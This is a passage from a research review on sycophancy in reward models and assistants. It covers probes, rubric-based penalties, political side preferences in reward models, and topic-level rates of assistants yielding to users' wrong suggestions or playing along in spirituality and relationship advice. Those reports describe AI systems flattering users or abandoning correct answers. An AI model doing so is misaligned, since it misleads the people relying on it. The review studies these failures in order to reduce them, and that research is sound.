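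The AllenAI result is weaker evidence against a single direction shared by all subjects. The researchers set aside separate questions from each dataset for fitting probes, so the GSM8K-MC experiment does not test whether a direction found in one subject works in another. The probe failed even on the kind of question used to fit it. This failure suggests that one direction cannot separate agreement from correctness in this model, and a direction that mixes the two would be a poor correction on any subject.

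BigBench comes closer to testing several subjects, because a single probe covered all 18 of its tasks. Wrongful agreement fell there for all five reward models, from 49% to 36% on average, compared with a drop of 4 points or less on each of the other datasets. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, it fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. So one direction can capture something about agreement that varied tasks share. However, every task contributed examples to the probe, and helpful agreement on BigBench also fell, from 56% to 23%.

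The paper tests transfer better for length bias than for agreement. The researchers fitted a length probe on mathematics problems and applied it to RewardBench 2, a general collection of prompts and answers. This reduced the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model, so the probe captured something that holds outside mathematics. A comparable test for agreement would, for example, fit the probe on MMLU and use it to rescore GSM8K-MC.

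To test whether the reward models distinguish wrongful from helpful agreement internally, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart from each model's activations. They measured the classifier's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.491 for DeBERTa to 0.771 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. On the corresponding test for long and short answers, the four newer models all scored at least 0.996.

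The paper's main discussion treats the low values as a sign that sycophancy is too complex for a linear correction, while the caption to the results describes both kinds of agreement as sharing a common direction. The caption's interpretation would fit a model that recognizes agreement in general, whether or not the user's suggestion is true. But the classifier never had to separate agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, so low values could also mean that the model represents neither kind of agreement clearly.

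The values roughly track behaviour. Skywork-Qwen-8B distinguishes the two kinds of agreement best and sides with mistaken users least, while DeBERTa is worst on both measures. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from five models, three of them from one family.

### From poems and mathematics to arguments

Much of what people ask assistants to judge is not factual. The rubric-based reward that Gaebler and colleagues built, the weighted sum of 89 grades described earlier, was tested on less clear-cut material. A user shares a piece of writing and says that they like or dislike it, and the assistant rates it from 1 to 5. The test measures the average difference between the ratings under the two opinions. Because the text is the same in both cases, its quality cancels out.

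The experiment used poems and mathematical solutions for training and arguments only for testing. Three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each graded the answers, ranked them and were then trained.

Nobody deliberately added sycophancy to the rankings. Each model read the constitution that Anthropic published for its assistant Claude, a long statement of how the assistant should behave, and picked the answer that best followed it. The researchers removed that answer and asked again until they had a full ranking. They then chose the weights that made these rankings most probable under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. At each step, the probability of picking answer y is

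P(y) = e^(r(y)) / (sum of e^r over the remaining answers)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, although all three models were given the same constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Giving an AI judge written principles therefore does not reliably prevent the bias toward agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in crowd-workers.

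The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward:

r_new = r − β_s · σ · (sycophancy grade + performative-independence grade)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the original reward over the available answers, and β_s sets the strength of the penalty. "Performative independence" means moving away from the user's opinion for show. Without that second grade, an answer that contradicted the user could avoid the penalty. Each training prompt had a pool of five answers, one for each rating, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest new reward. They then trained the language model to imitate the selected answers.

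As the penalty grew, the difference between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models, on arguments as well as on poems and mathematics. With the strongest penalties, it was smaller than in any of the existing assistants tested for comparison. The researchers attribute the remaining difference partly to grading errors, since even a heavy penalty won't prevent a sycophantic answer from being selected if the grader misses the sycophancy.

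They also fitted a version of the reward in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights, nor undesirable ones positive weights. This rules out a reward like Gemma's, which gave sycophancy a positive weight, without anyone having to inspect it first. The results under the penalty were qualitatively similar, which is unsurprising because a large penalty outweighs a small positive weight. The constraint is more useful for behaviours that a developer has not thought to check.

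The trained assistants applied what they had learned to arguments, which is encouraging but does not show that the reward would also work for that subject. The researchers used the reward to select answers only about poems and mathematical solutions, and did not measure whether it scored sycophantic answers about arguments equally low. The task also kept the same form, with a text, a stated like or dislike and a rating out of five, so an assistant could have learned to disregard one type of remark. Someone who argues at length for a higher minimum wage and asks whether the assistant agrees presents a rather different problem.

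This reward is also not a close substitute for ordinary reward models. On a test of helpfulness and harm, its rankings for Gemma and Qwen matched those of five neural reward models about as well as the neural models matched one another. The match was poorer on the other tests, including the one for sycophancy.

Gaebler and colleagues trained ordinary reward models in a separate experiment on gender bias. An assistant had to recommend one of two jobs to a person with a typically female or male name. They took 400 preference pairs and, wherever the preferred recommendation went against a gender stereotype, reversed the preference with probability q. They fine-tuned five neural reward models on the altered pairs, used each to select answers about jobs, and trained assistants on those answers.

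As q rose, assistants trained with the neural reward models recommended stereotypical jobs much more often. They also began to recommend films based on the person's gender, although the biased data contained no films. Assistants trained with the rubric-based reward changed little on either task. Its rubric records whether an answer treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so the reward can hardly favor the stereotype.

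This experiment shows that preference labels about one subject can change an assistant's behaviour on another. A bias towards agreement might spread in the same way, but a single bias about gender is weak evidence for that. The spread from jobs to films again took place in the assistants, because the reward models had selected only answers about jobs. Scoring pairs of film recommendations with the biased reward models would have shown whether they too had learned a general rule.

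## Where reward models favour one side of an issue

Issues such as gun control and taxation have no agreed correct side, but reward models can still favour one. This side preference, b in the crossed test, can look like sycophancy when the user holds the favoured view and hide sycophancy when the user holds the opposing view. It is easier to measure than the agreement preference because the tester needs only two opposing statements and no user.

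### Paired political statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. One pair contrasts making paid family leave a legal requirement with leaving it to employers. The researchers scored this dataset, TwinViews, with three open reward models, the smallest from OpenAssistant and the largest, UltraRM, with 13 billion parameters. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap grew with model size. The models also differ in training data and method, so size may not be the cause.

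To compare topics, they fitted a linear regression:

score = model + topic + lean + (topic × lean)

The coefficient on lean is −0.516, where a negative number means that left-leaning statements score higher. The last term adjusts this coefficient for each topic, by −0.855 for climate change and +0.641 for taxation. The lean on a topic is the sum of the two numbers, so left-leaning statements score 1.371 higher on climate change and right-leaning ones score 0.125 higher on taxation. The table gives these sums for nine of the 15 topics. Its last column covers a second group of reward models, which Fulay and colleagues trained only to tell true statements from false ones.

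| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained only on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Animal rights | −1.359 | −0.013 |
| Renewable energy | −0.860 | −0.111 |
| Gun control | −0.715 | −0.045 |
| Labour unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| Minimum wage | −0.599 | −0.014 |
| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Immigration | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |

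Taxation is the only one of the 15 topics on which the preference-trained models favour the right, and the true lean there could be zero because the standard errors are large (0.139 and 0.182 for the two parts of the sum). The regression also pools raw scores from three models that may use different scales, so a model with more widely spread scores has more influence on the result.

Differences of this size could easily mislead a one-sided test of sycophancy. If agreeing with the user added 0.6 to the score on every topic, agreeing with a right-leaning user would score 0.77 lower than disagreeing on climate change and 0.73 higher on taxation, even though the preference for agreement was the same on both.

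TwinViews cannot measure that agreement preference, because no user states a position. But a model may still assume one. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave political questionnaires to six assistants, all of which leaned left when the prompt did not describe the person asking. When the prompt described that person as a conservative Republican, the assistants that had leaned furthest left moved furthest to the right (correlation 0.80). The paper concludes that part of the original lean was deference to the sort of person who usually runs such tests. If a reward model likewise assumed a default user with position u₀, the measured gap would be 2(b + a·u₀) instead of 2b. Nobody seems to have checked this for reward models. A crossed test avoids the problem by stating the user's position in every prompt.

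### Training on truth alone

Fulay and colleagues built the second group of reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public training data. They trained each size on each of four datasets: questions that invite misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. Eleven of the 12 resulting reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

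Fulay and colleagues do not settle what causes this lean. Political content in the training data does not explain it, since such content made up about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed what they found before training. They also considered whether style could explain it, since false statements and right-leaning statements might, for example, both contain more negations. A simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words showed a matching lean on the dataset of facts written by language models, but not on the other three.

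One possible cause is that the evidence favours left-wing positions. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, and cites this experiment in support. An honest model must accept the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. If Hagendorff is right, some of the reward model's preference for one side reflects accuracy, and removing it would make the model worse.

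This is convincing for statements that contradict established facts, but most of the TwinViews pairs that Fulay and colleagues print are about what governments should do. Evidence can show whether a basic income discourages work, but not how much discouragement would be acceptable in return for less poverty, and a dataset of science questions doesn't settle that either.

The pattern across topics also fits the explanation badly. Scientific consensus is probably clearest on climate change, yet the truth-trained models favour the left by only 0.066 on that topic, compared with 0.232 on labour unions, and they favour the right on the death penalty. If evidence explained the lean in both groups of reward models, both should lean most strongly on the same topics. But the correlation between the two groups across all 15 topics, calculated from the published coefficients, is only about 0.16. Noise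 in the estimates would lower this figure, but probably not enough to hide a strong relationship.

Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness concerns values rather than evidence. Developers train assistants to avoid harm and treat people fairly, and place little emphasis on authority, loyalty or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. A developer may have good reasons for those priorities. But a preference for one side that comes from them is a choice of values, so it can't be defended by saying that the evidence supports that side.

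### Comparing reward scores with survey answers

Statements labelled left or right leave out most of the ways in which people's opinions differ. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with survey respondents instead. The main source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward model scores each possible answer c to a question q, and a softmax turns the scores into shares:

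share of answer c = e^(r(q, c)) / (sum of e^r over all the answers to q)

For each question, the distance between the model's shares and the group's is divided by the largest possible distance, and the result is subtracted from 1. Alignment with the group is the average of these values over the questions, and a value of 1 is a perfect match.

The level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, a second dataset, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. The ranking of groups by alignment was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models on OpinionQA. The correlation was higher among income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and worst with some religious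 groups and people with more extreme political views.

That seems hard to reconcile with the left lean in TwinViews, especially as UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model appear in both studies. The alignment measure may partly explain the discrepancy. If a reward model scores one of two answers 0.1 higher, the answers get shares of 52.5% and 47.5%. Its alignment is then 0.975 with an evenly divided group, but only 0.625 with a group in which 90% choose the answer it prefers. A reward model with small score differences will therefore align best with divided groups on this measure, even if it consistently prefers the answers of a more united group. This could also produce similar rankings in models that share no opinions.

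Elle also added a group's identity to the prompt in three ways: a short biography, an instruction to answer like a member of the group, and a survey question about identity with its answer. The effect sizes were 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, respectively. The paper's text reports almost no statistically significant effects, but all three tests gave p < 0.001, so it is more accurate to call the effects real but small. Most reward models matched a group's answers better without the added identity, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

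This is weak evidence against a strong preference for agreement. A reward model that favoured agreement and could predict the group's typical opinions should have moved towards the group's answers. But the prompts gave an identity and no opinion, and the models, all from 2024 or earlier, may have been poor at inferring opinions from identities.

### What a reward model inherits

Hagendorff argues that political lean enters after pretraining, when developers train a model on feedback. The evidence is mixed. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that base models were further right than fine-tuned ones. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models already recommended mostly left-leaning policies for the United States, though the skew was generally milder than in assistants. Both studies examined models that write text. A reward model starts from such a model,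 so it could inherit a lean before it is trained on any preference data.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested directly whether reward models inherit values from pretraining, using values that are not specifically political. They gave reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every item in the model's vocabulary as an answer. They compared words about individual achievement (agency), such as "freedom" and "success", with words about relationships (communion), such as "love" and "family". Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Google's Gemma did.

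These ten models also differed in other respects, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same preference data, loss and training settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. Runs with other amounts of data needed roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Before any reward training, the base models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words.

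In the group's earlier analysis of ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the models ranked words, leaving most of it to preference data, training method and chance. This figure describes only differences between models, so it would not reflect any bias that Llama and Gemma share.

These results don't show that reward models inherit political side preferences in the same proportion. Among words for moral values, the Llama models ranked authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Both lists mix values associated with the left and the right, so neither family appears more conservative. Repeating the experiment with TwinViews instead of single words would answer the question.

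### Whether to call it overfitting

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Saying that a reward model overfits to particular issues suggests that it has seen many comparisons about gun control, for instance, and has learned which side usually won. A preference for one side could also come from the base model or from opinions the raters share, and each source would leave different evidence.

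If the bias comes from the base model, reward models that share a base should favour the same sides even after training on different preference data. The bias should also be present at the start of training and weaken as the amount of preference data grows. Christian and colleagues found this pattern for agency and communion. The problem would then be that the preference data had changed the model too little, which is nearly the opposite of overfitting.

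An experiment could test whether raters' shared opinions cause the side preference by replacing the raters while keeping the base model and the pairs of answers fixed. If the new raters hold the opposite views, the preference should reverse wherever the two groups disagree. None of the studies above ran this experiment. A reward model that learns the majority view of its raters has fitted its data correctly, so the remedy is to recruit different raters or balance their opinions.

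If overfitting in the strict sense causes reward models to favour one side, the preference should be strong on issues with many training pairs and weak on issues with few. Removing the pairs about an issue should then remove the preference on that issue. The truth-trained reward models leaned left on issues that their training data barely mentioned, which suggests that overfitting is not the whole explanation. It could still explain why the preference-trained models lean so much further on climate change than on immigration. Testing that would require a count of the pairs on each issue in the models' preference data, which Fulay and colleagues do not give.

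The sources may also combine. A base model has probably learned that people who want stricter climate policy tend to favour stronger unions. If raters then reward one side on climate, the reward model may come to favour the same political camp on unions, even if the preference data contains no pairs about unions. A side preference learned from a few issues could spread to many others this way, and a developer who checked only the issues in the preference data would miss part of it.

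A developer can most easily change a reward's preference for one side of an issue without affecting sycophancy if the reward separates the two. Gaebler and colleagues built a rubric-based reward that does this by giving political lean its own weight.

### Accuracy on issues outside the training data

Overfitting should also make a reward model less accurate on new issues. Nobody appears to have compared an ordinary reward model's accuracy on political issues inside and outside its preference data, but two studies come close. Both trained a model to predict how a particular person will judge a text, given that person's written opinion.

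Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, wanted a language model to write statements that a divided group could accept. They collected opinions from people in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. They trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on 10,434 pairs of statements to predict which statement in a pair a given person would agree with more. They grouped the questions into more than 100 topics and excluded 14 topics (302 questions) from training.

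They used the reward model for best-of-N selection, keeping whichever of 16 statements had the highest average predicted agreement across the group. Comparing these with statements drawn without any selection isolates the reward model's contribution. In a regression on people's agreement ratings, selection had a coefficient of 0.12 (standard error 0.047) on new questions from training topics and 0.26 (0.071) on unseen topics. So the reward model's predictions helped at least as much on unseen topics. The unseen questions may have been easier, because only 37% of them divided the group that discussed them, compared with 51% of the others. (The groups were also smaller, which makes a dissenter less likely.)

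*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports the opposite. A small scorer based on DeBERTa was trained on ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, refugees and tipping. Each annotator wrote an opinion and then rated a summary of other people's opinions. The table gives the rank correlation between the scorer's output and the ratings, first on the ten training questions and then on two new ones about phones in schools and flexible work.

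| Rating | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects the annotator's view | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Informative | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Fit for policymakers to use | 0.38 | 0.23 |

A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, also did worse on the new questions. Its correlation for the first rating, the one closest to agreement, fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

The drop probably overstates the effect of a new topic. Six annotators rated each summary, and the researchers split the ratings at random into training and test sets. Nearly every summary in the test set for the ten original questions must therefore have appeared in training with other annotators' ratings, so the scorer could do well partly by memorising which summaries people liked. It could not do this on the new questions. The drop was also smaller for the two ratings that depend most on the annotator's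 own opinion than for informativeness and neutrality, which suggests that memorisation accounts for a good part of it.

The number of training topics may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies, since Bakker and colleagues trained on roughly ten times as many. Their reward model was also far larger, and the two studies measured success differently. Both models were trained on labels for how well a text suits a particular person, which encouraged them to compare the text with that person's opinion. An ordinary reward model learns only which answer a rater preferred, and on an issue where raters mostly agree, it can predict that without using the user's opinion.

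## Whether trained assistants agree more on some topics

Researchers have tested reward models mainly on factual questions, so most of the evidence about opinions comes from trained assistants. This is indirect evidence about reward models, because an assistant's answers also reflect its base model, the rest of its training and its system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation).

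### Politics, philosophy and language research

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced an early test of whether models agree with users' opinions. Users in the test describe themselves before asking about politics, philosophy or language-processing research, as they do in the opinion test later given to Tülu 3. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perez and colleagues found that larger models agreed with users more, and that RLHF did not reduce this tendency and sometimes increased it.

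Wei and colleagues ran the same three tests on PaLM, a family of Google language models. Averaged over the subjects, agreement rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter base model to the 62-billion one, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Fine-tuning the smallest model on example answers to instructions, without a reward model, raised agreement by 26.0%. When the users' opinions were left out, the models did not favour the answers that would have matched them, so a preference for one side doesn't explain the results.

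These averages cannot show whether agreement differed between the subjects, but Wei and colleagues also tested arithmetic, using 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest fine-tuned model rejected nearly all of the sums. When the user endorsed the sum, all the models tended to accept it. The models therefore tended to agree with users on arithmetic as well as on political opinions, although these models are now old. They also noted that ChatGPT and Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests, and suggested that extra training data or system prompts might be responsible.

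### Facts about people, arts and sports

The most detailed comparison of topics uses factual questions. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open assistants 42,608 short-answer questions. Each assistant answered every question once without a user opinion, and again after the user suggested a right or wrong answer in 21 different wordings. The sycophancy rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

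Four language models sorted the questions by topic, and the researchers kept only those that all four put under the same topic. Three of these models also answered the questions, and the researchers measured each question's difficulty by how many got it right, from none (hardest) to all three (easiest). The table gives the sycophancy rate for seven topics, averaged over the assistants. It leaves out the politics and miscellaneous topics, which had only 119 and 52 questions.

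| Topic | All questions | None of 3 correct | 1 correct | 2 correct | All 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and biography | 23.6% | 48.4% | 35.6% | 27.2% | 15.7% |
| Arts and entertainment | 24.6% | 47.3% | 35.4% | 26.5% | 15.5% |
| Sports | 25.6% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 31.4% | 13.1% |
| Geography | 14.9% | 43.2% | 32.0% | 23.4% | 10.7% |
| History | 12.9% | 41.5% | 31.0% | 20.3% | 9.1% |
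| Science and technology | 15.5% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 25.3% | 10.9% |
| Culture and religion | 14.3% | 43.1% | 36.2% | 21.0% | 10.5% |

Agreement across all questions averages about 10 percentage points higher for people, arts and sports than for the other four topics. Among questions at the same level of difficulty, the gap is 2.6 to 5.9 points, so difficulty seems to explain about half of the original gap. The remaining gap is clearest on the easier questions. On the hardest questions, the rate for science matches the rates for arts and sports, and at the next-hardest level, the culture and religion topic has a higher rate than people and arts.

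Seo and colleagues suggest that assistants hold facts about particular people, works and events less firmly, so a user's opinion influences them more. Two other results fit this explanation. On people, arts and sports, the assistants also adopted correct suggestions more often, at 56–62% compared with 44–54% on the other four topics. When an assistant's first answer was wrong and the user suggested another wrong one, it gave the right answer 6–7% of the time on those three topics, compared with 12–15% on the other four.

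However, stronger deference to users on those topics would also produce these results. The same ambiguity arises with reward models, where a wrong suggestion may win because the correct answer had only a narrow lead or because agreement earns a larger bonus. The difficulty levels don't resolve it, because they reflect which questions three models outside the test answered correctly. The tested assistant may still have low confidence in its answer to a question that all three got right. A better check would compare topics at equal confidence, measured by the probability each assistant assigned to its original answer.

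Wording had a larger effect than topic. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and asked what "we" thought, a wrong suggestion lowered average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Whether the user claimed or disclaimed expertise in the subject changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Seo and colleagues caution that the "we" wording may change the task, because it attributes the opinion to the assistant too. Still, a comparison of topics could easily mislead if users phrased their opinions differently on each one.

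Results varied even more between individual questions. When asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, the assistants switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 84% of trials with a wrong suggestion. Suggestions for this type of question were not always plainly false, because some named a broader or narrower category, such as "reptile" or "viper" for a snake.

### Political identity and stated opinion

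Unlike factual questions, political questions usually lack a correct answer for the assistant to defend. In political tests, the assistant may also have to guess the user's position before agreeing with it. For example, if a user only claims to be liberal, an assistant that gives a liberal view on the minimum wage is guessing that the user shares that view.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an identity from that of an opinion. The study used 450 policy dilemmas, divided equally among the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, after which low-paid workers earn 20% more and 12% of small businesses move operations elsewhere.

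Thirteen assistants commented on each item under four conditions: no information about the user, a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion from the user, and both the description and the opinion. The groups were nine types of American voter identified by the Pew Research Center. Three language models scored every comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers subtracted each assistant's score in the no-information condition from its scores in the other three.

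They then took the difference between the shift towards right-leaning users and the shift towards left-leaning ones. Like the crossed test, this covers users on both sides, so an assistant's usual lean largely cancels out. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 4.6 points when users gave only an identity and 10.3 when they gave only an opinion. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15.8 for identity and −5.2 for opinion, where the negative value means that the assistant moved away from the opinions users gave. Across the 13 assistants, the identity and opinion differences had a rank correlation of −0.76.

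An assistant that tailors its answers to the user's identity may therefore appear more sycophantic on topics where the user's view is easier to guess. For example, a committed conservative's position on taxes is easier to predict than their position on internet access. A test that states the user's opinion outright avoids this problem, but it would miss most of Kimi K2.5's sycophancy.

The identities in this experiment came with descriptions. The description of Faith and Flag Conservatives includes their preference for military strength over diplomacy, which is close to an opinion on some of the diplomacy dilemmas. The prompt also told the assistant that it was writing an analysis for a user with the given identity. Both features probably increased the effect of identity.

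When users gave both an identity and an opinion, the average size of the shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, well below the sum of the separate effects (6.6 to 10.5). In some cases where the two conflicted, identity had the larger effect. For example, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved nearly 7 points to the right when a Committed Conservative user argued for a left-leaning position.

These conflicts may be less clear than they appear. One supposedly right-leaning text that Fu and colleagues print, written in the voice of a left-wing user, ends by calling for paid family leave to be a right. If other texts also argued for the user's usual side, the assistants were sometimes following the text's opinion. The scores are also less reliable in this condition. Correlations between pairs of judges fell as low as 0.38 for the shifts, and the judges' average correlated at 0.63 with human ratings.

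The main results pool the five policy areas, but Fu and colleagues also recorded how often an answer treated one position as the only defensible one. Adding an identity raised the average rate across the 13 assistants from 8% to 26% on the economy, but only from 26% to 33% on diplomacy. The smaller increase does not show that identity matters less on diplomacy, because the rate does not measure which side an answer favours. An answer that was already one-sided can switch to the user's side without changing the rate.

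Fu and colleagues also tested the effect of system prompts by telling five of the assistants to adopt a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and repeating the experiment. The persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variance in an assistant's political position, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far a user moved it. In the notation of the crossed test, the persona changed b but barely changed a, so a system prompt of this kind would mainly distort tests in which all users take the same side.

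### Personal advice and other subjects

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 150 prompts in each of 33 categories, from personal finance to conspiracy theories. The paper itself gives only rates pooled over the categories. Rates for each category would need careful interpretation, because each prompt states an opinion and asks "Don't you agree?", and the paper does not describe pairing opinions with their opposites. An assistant might disagree more about conspiracy theories than about parenting just because more of the opinions in the conspiracy prompts were bad.

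Anthropic has measured how often Claude is sycophantic on different topics. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its researchers randomly sampled a million conversations and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. They sorted 37,657 such conversations into nine domains and used an automatic classifier to judge sycophancy by whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

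The two exceptions, spirituality and relationships, account for a large share of the total. The news site ThePrint reports that spirituality made up less than 5% of the guidance conversations and relationships about three times as much. If those shares were 4% and 12%, the average rate across the other seven domains would be only about 5%.

These differences are large, but they reflect more than agreement. ThePrint quotes Anthropic's explanation that, in conversations about spirituality, Claude sometimes played a fortune teller and gave users the predictions they wanted. That is closer to performing a requested role than to endorsing a disputed claim. Users also behaved differently across the conversations. Someone describing a quarrel with a partner usually gives only one side of it, and a user who challenges Claude's first answer gives it another chance to yield. Claude might be equally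 inclined to yield in every domain and still yield more often where users press harder.

The rates can also change from one version of an assistant to the next. Anthropic used these findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, then tested both models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It reports that both were significantly less sycophantic, overall and in conversations about relationships.

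### Working back to the reward model

With an assistant's rates of agreement from both before and after training, a rough calculation of the reward model's preference is possible. If only an agreeing and a disagreeing answer are possible, the ideal training formula gives

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + β·g

where p₀ and p₁ are the rates of agreement before and after training on the scores, and g is the agreeing answer's lead in score. Suppose that agreement rises from 80% to 88% on one topic and from 30% to 44% on another. The second increase looks much larger, but β·g is about 0.61 for both.

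Doing this separately for users on each side and averaging the results would give 2a·β for each topic and remove the effect of reward models' known preferences for particular sides. Because β is the same for all topics, the results would show whether a is twice as large on nuclear energy as on the minimum wage, even if β is unknown.

For an assistant trained by direct preference optimisation, the calculation measures the implicit reward itself. That reward is defined, up to a constant for each prompt, as

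r = (1/β) · ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

Developers have released Tülu 3 from before and after this stage, so anyone could score prepared answers on many topics in this way.

With a separate reward model, the assistant's behaviour is a less reliable guide to what the reward model favours. Real training stops short of the ideal result, and it changes the assistant most on the kinds of prompt it uses. If those prompts included little philosophy, agreement on philosophy might hardly change even if the reward model strongly rewarded it. What an assistant learns on one subject can also spread to others, as the bias about jobs spread to films in the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, so an assistant could become equally agreeable on every topic even if its reward model rewarded agreement on only a few. Developers who have the reward model can avoid these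 problems by using it to score the same answers directly.

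## Which training data and corrections reduce the preference for agreement

A developer who finds that a reward model favours agreement can change its training data or correct its scores afterwards. One option is to add topics to the training data, since stance classifiers trained on more topics did slightly better on new ones. However, those classifiers only had to recognize agreement, and a reward model that gets better at recognizing agreement could also reward it more.

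### What more topics would teach

Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time on every topic, and each topic has 100 comparisons between an answer for a position and an answer against it, each from a different user. If 90 of the users are for the position, the for-answer wins 54 comparisons with them and 4 with the other ten, or 58 in total. A reward model that always favoured the for-answer would predict 58 choices correctly, almost as many as the 60 it would get by favouring agreement. If only 10 users are for the position, the for-answer wins 42 comparisons, so always favouring it would do worse than guessing, while favouring agreement would still predict 60 choices correctly.

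Instead of a general preference for agreement, the reward model could learn which side is popular on each topic. But if the popular side wins 58 of 100 comparisons on a topic, that is weak evidence, because a fair coin gives 58 or more heads in 100 tosses about 7% of the time. Over 100 topics, agreeing answers win about 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons, which would almost never happen by chance. Training on more topics should therefore weaken preferences for particular sides and may strengthen a general preference for agreement. A preference for one side could still survive if it applies across many topics. For example, if most users on every topic belong to the same political camp, favouring that camp predicts 58% of choices on every topic.

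Training on more topics would not strengthen the preference for agreement if agreeing answers won half of the comparisons between equally good answers on each topic, because agreement would then not help predict which answer wins. Balancing only the total is not enough. Suppose that agreeing answers win 70 of 100 comparisons on nuclear energy and 50 of 100 on the minimum wage. A developer could balance the total by counting each win for a disagreeing answer 1.5 times. Agreeing answers would then have 61% of the weight on nuclear energy and 40% on the minimum wage, leaving a bias toward agreement on nuclear energy and creating a bias against it on the minimum wage.

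Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend but have not tested a finer version of this correction. Developers would check and reweight preference data by the validity of the user's claim, its subject and the user's openness to disagreement.

The argument about topics rests on invented numbers, not experiments. It could be tested directly by training reward models on different numbers of topics, with the total number of comparisons fixed, and then running the crossed test on new topics. If the argument is right, *a* would grow with the number of topics and *b* would shrink. Published experiments of this kind on reward models are hard to find.

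Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues provides indirect evidence, because it changed the scoring criteria while keeping the prompts the same. They trained a small assistant, Llama 3.2 3B, on 30,823 varied prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and a language model scored its answers against a written rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. The social-harmony rubric favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

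After 1,000 training steps, the assistants trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral rubric. The difference went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training. So a broad set of prompts did not prevent the judge's preferences from affecting how often the assistant agreed. But the effect was small, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

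### Claims that are true or false whatever the user thinks

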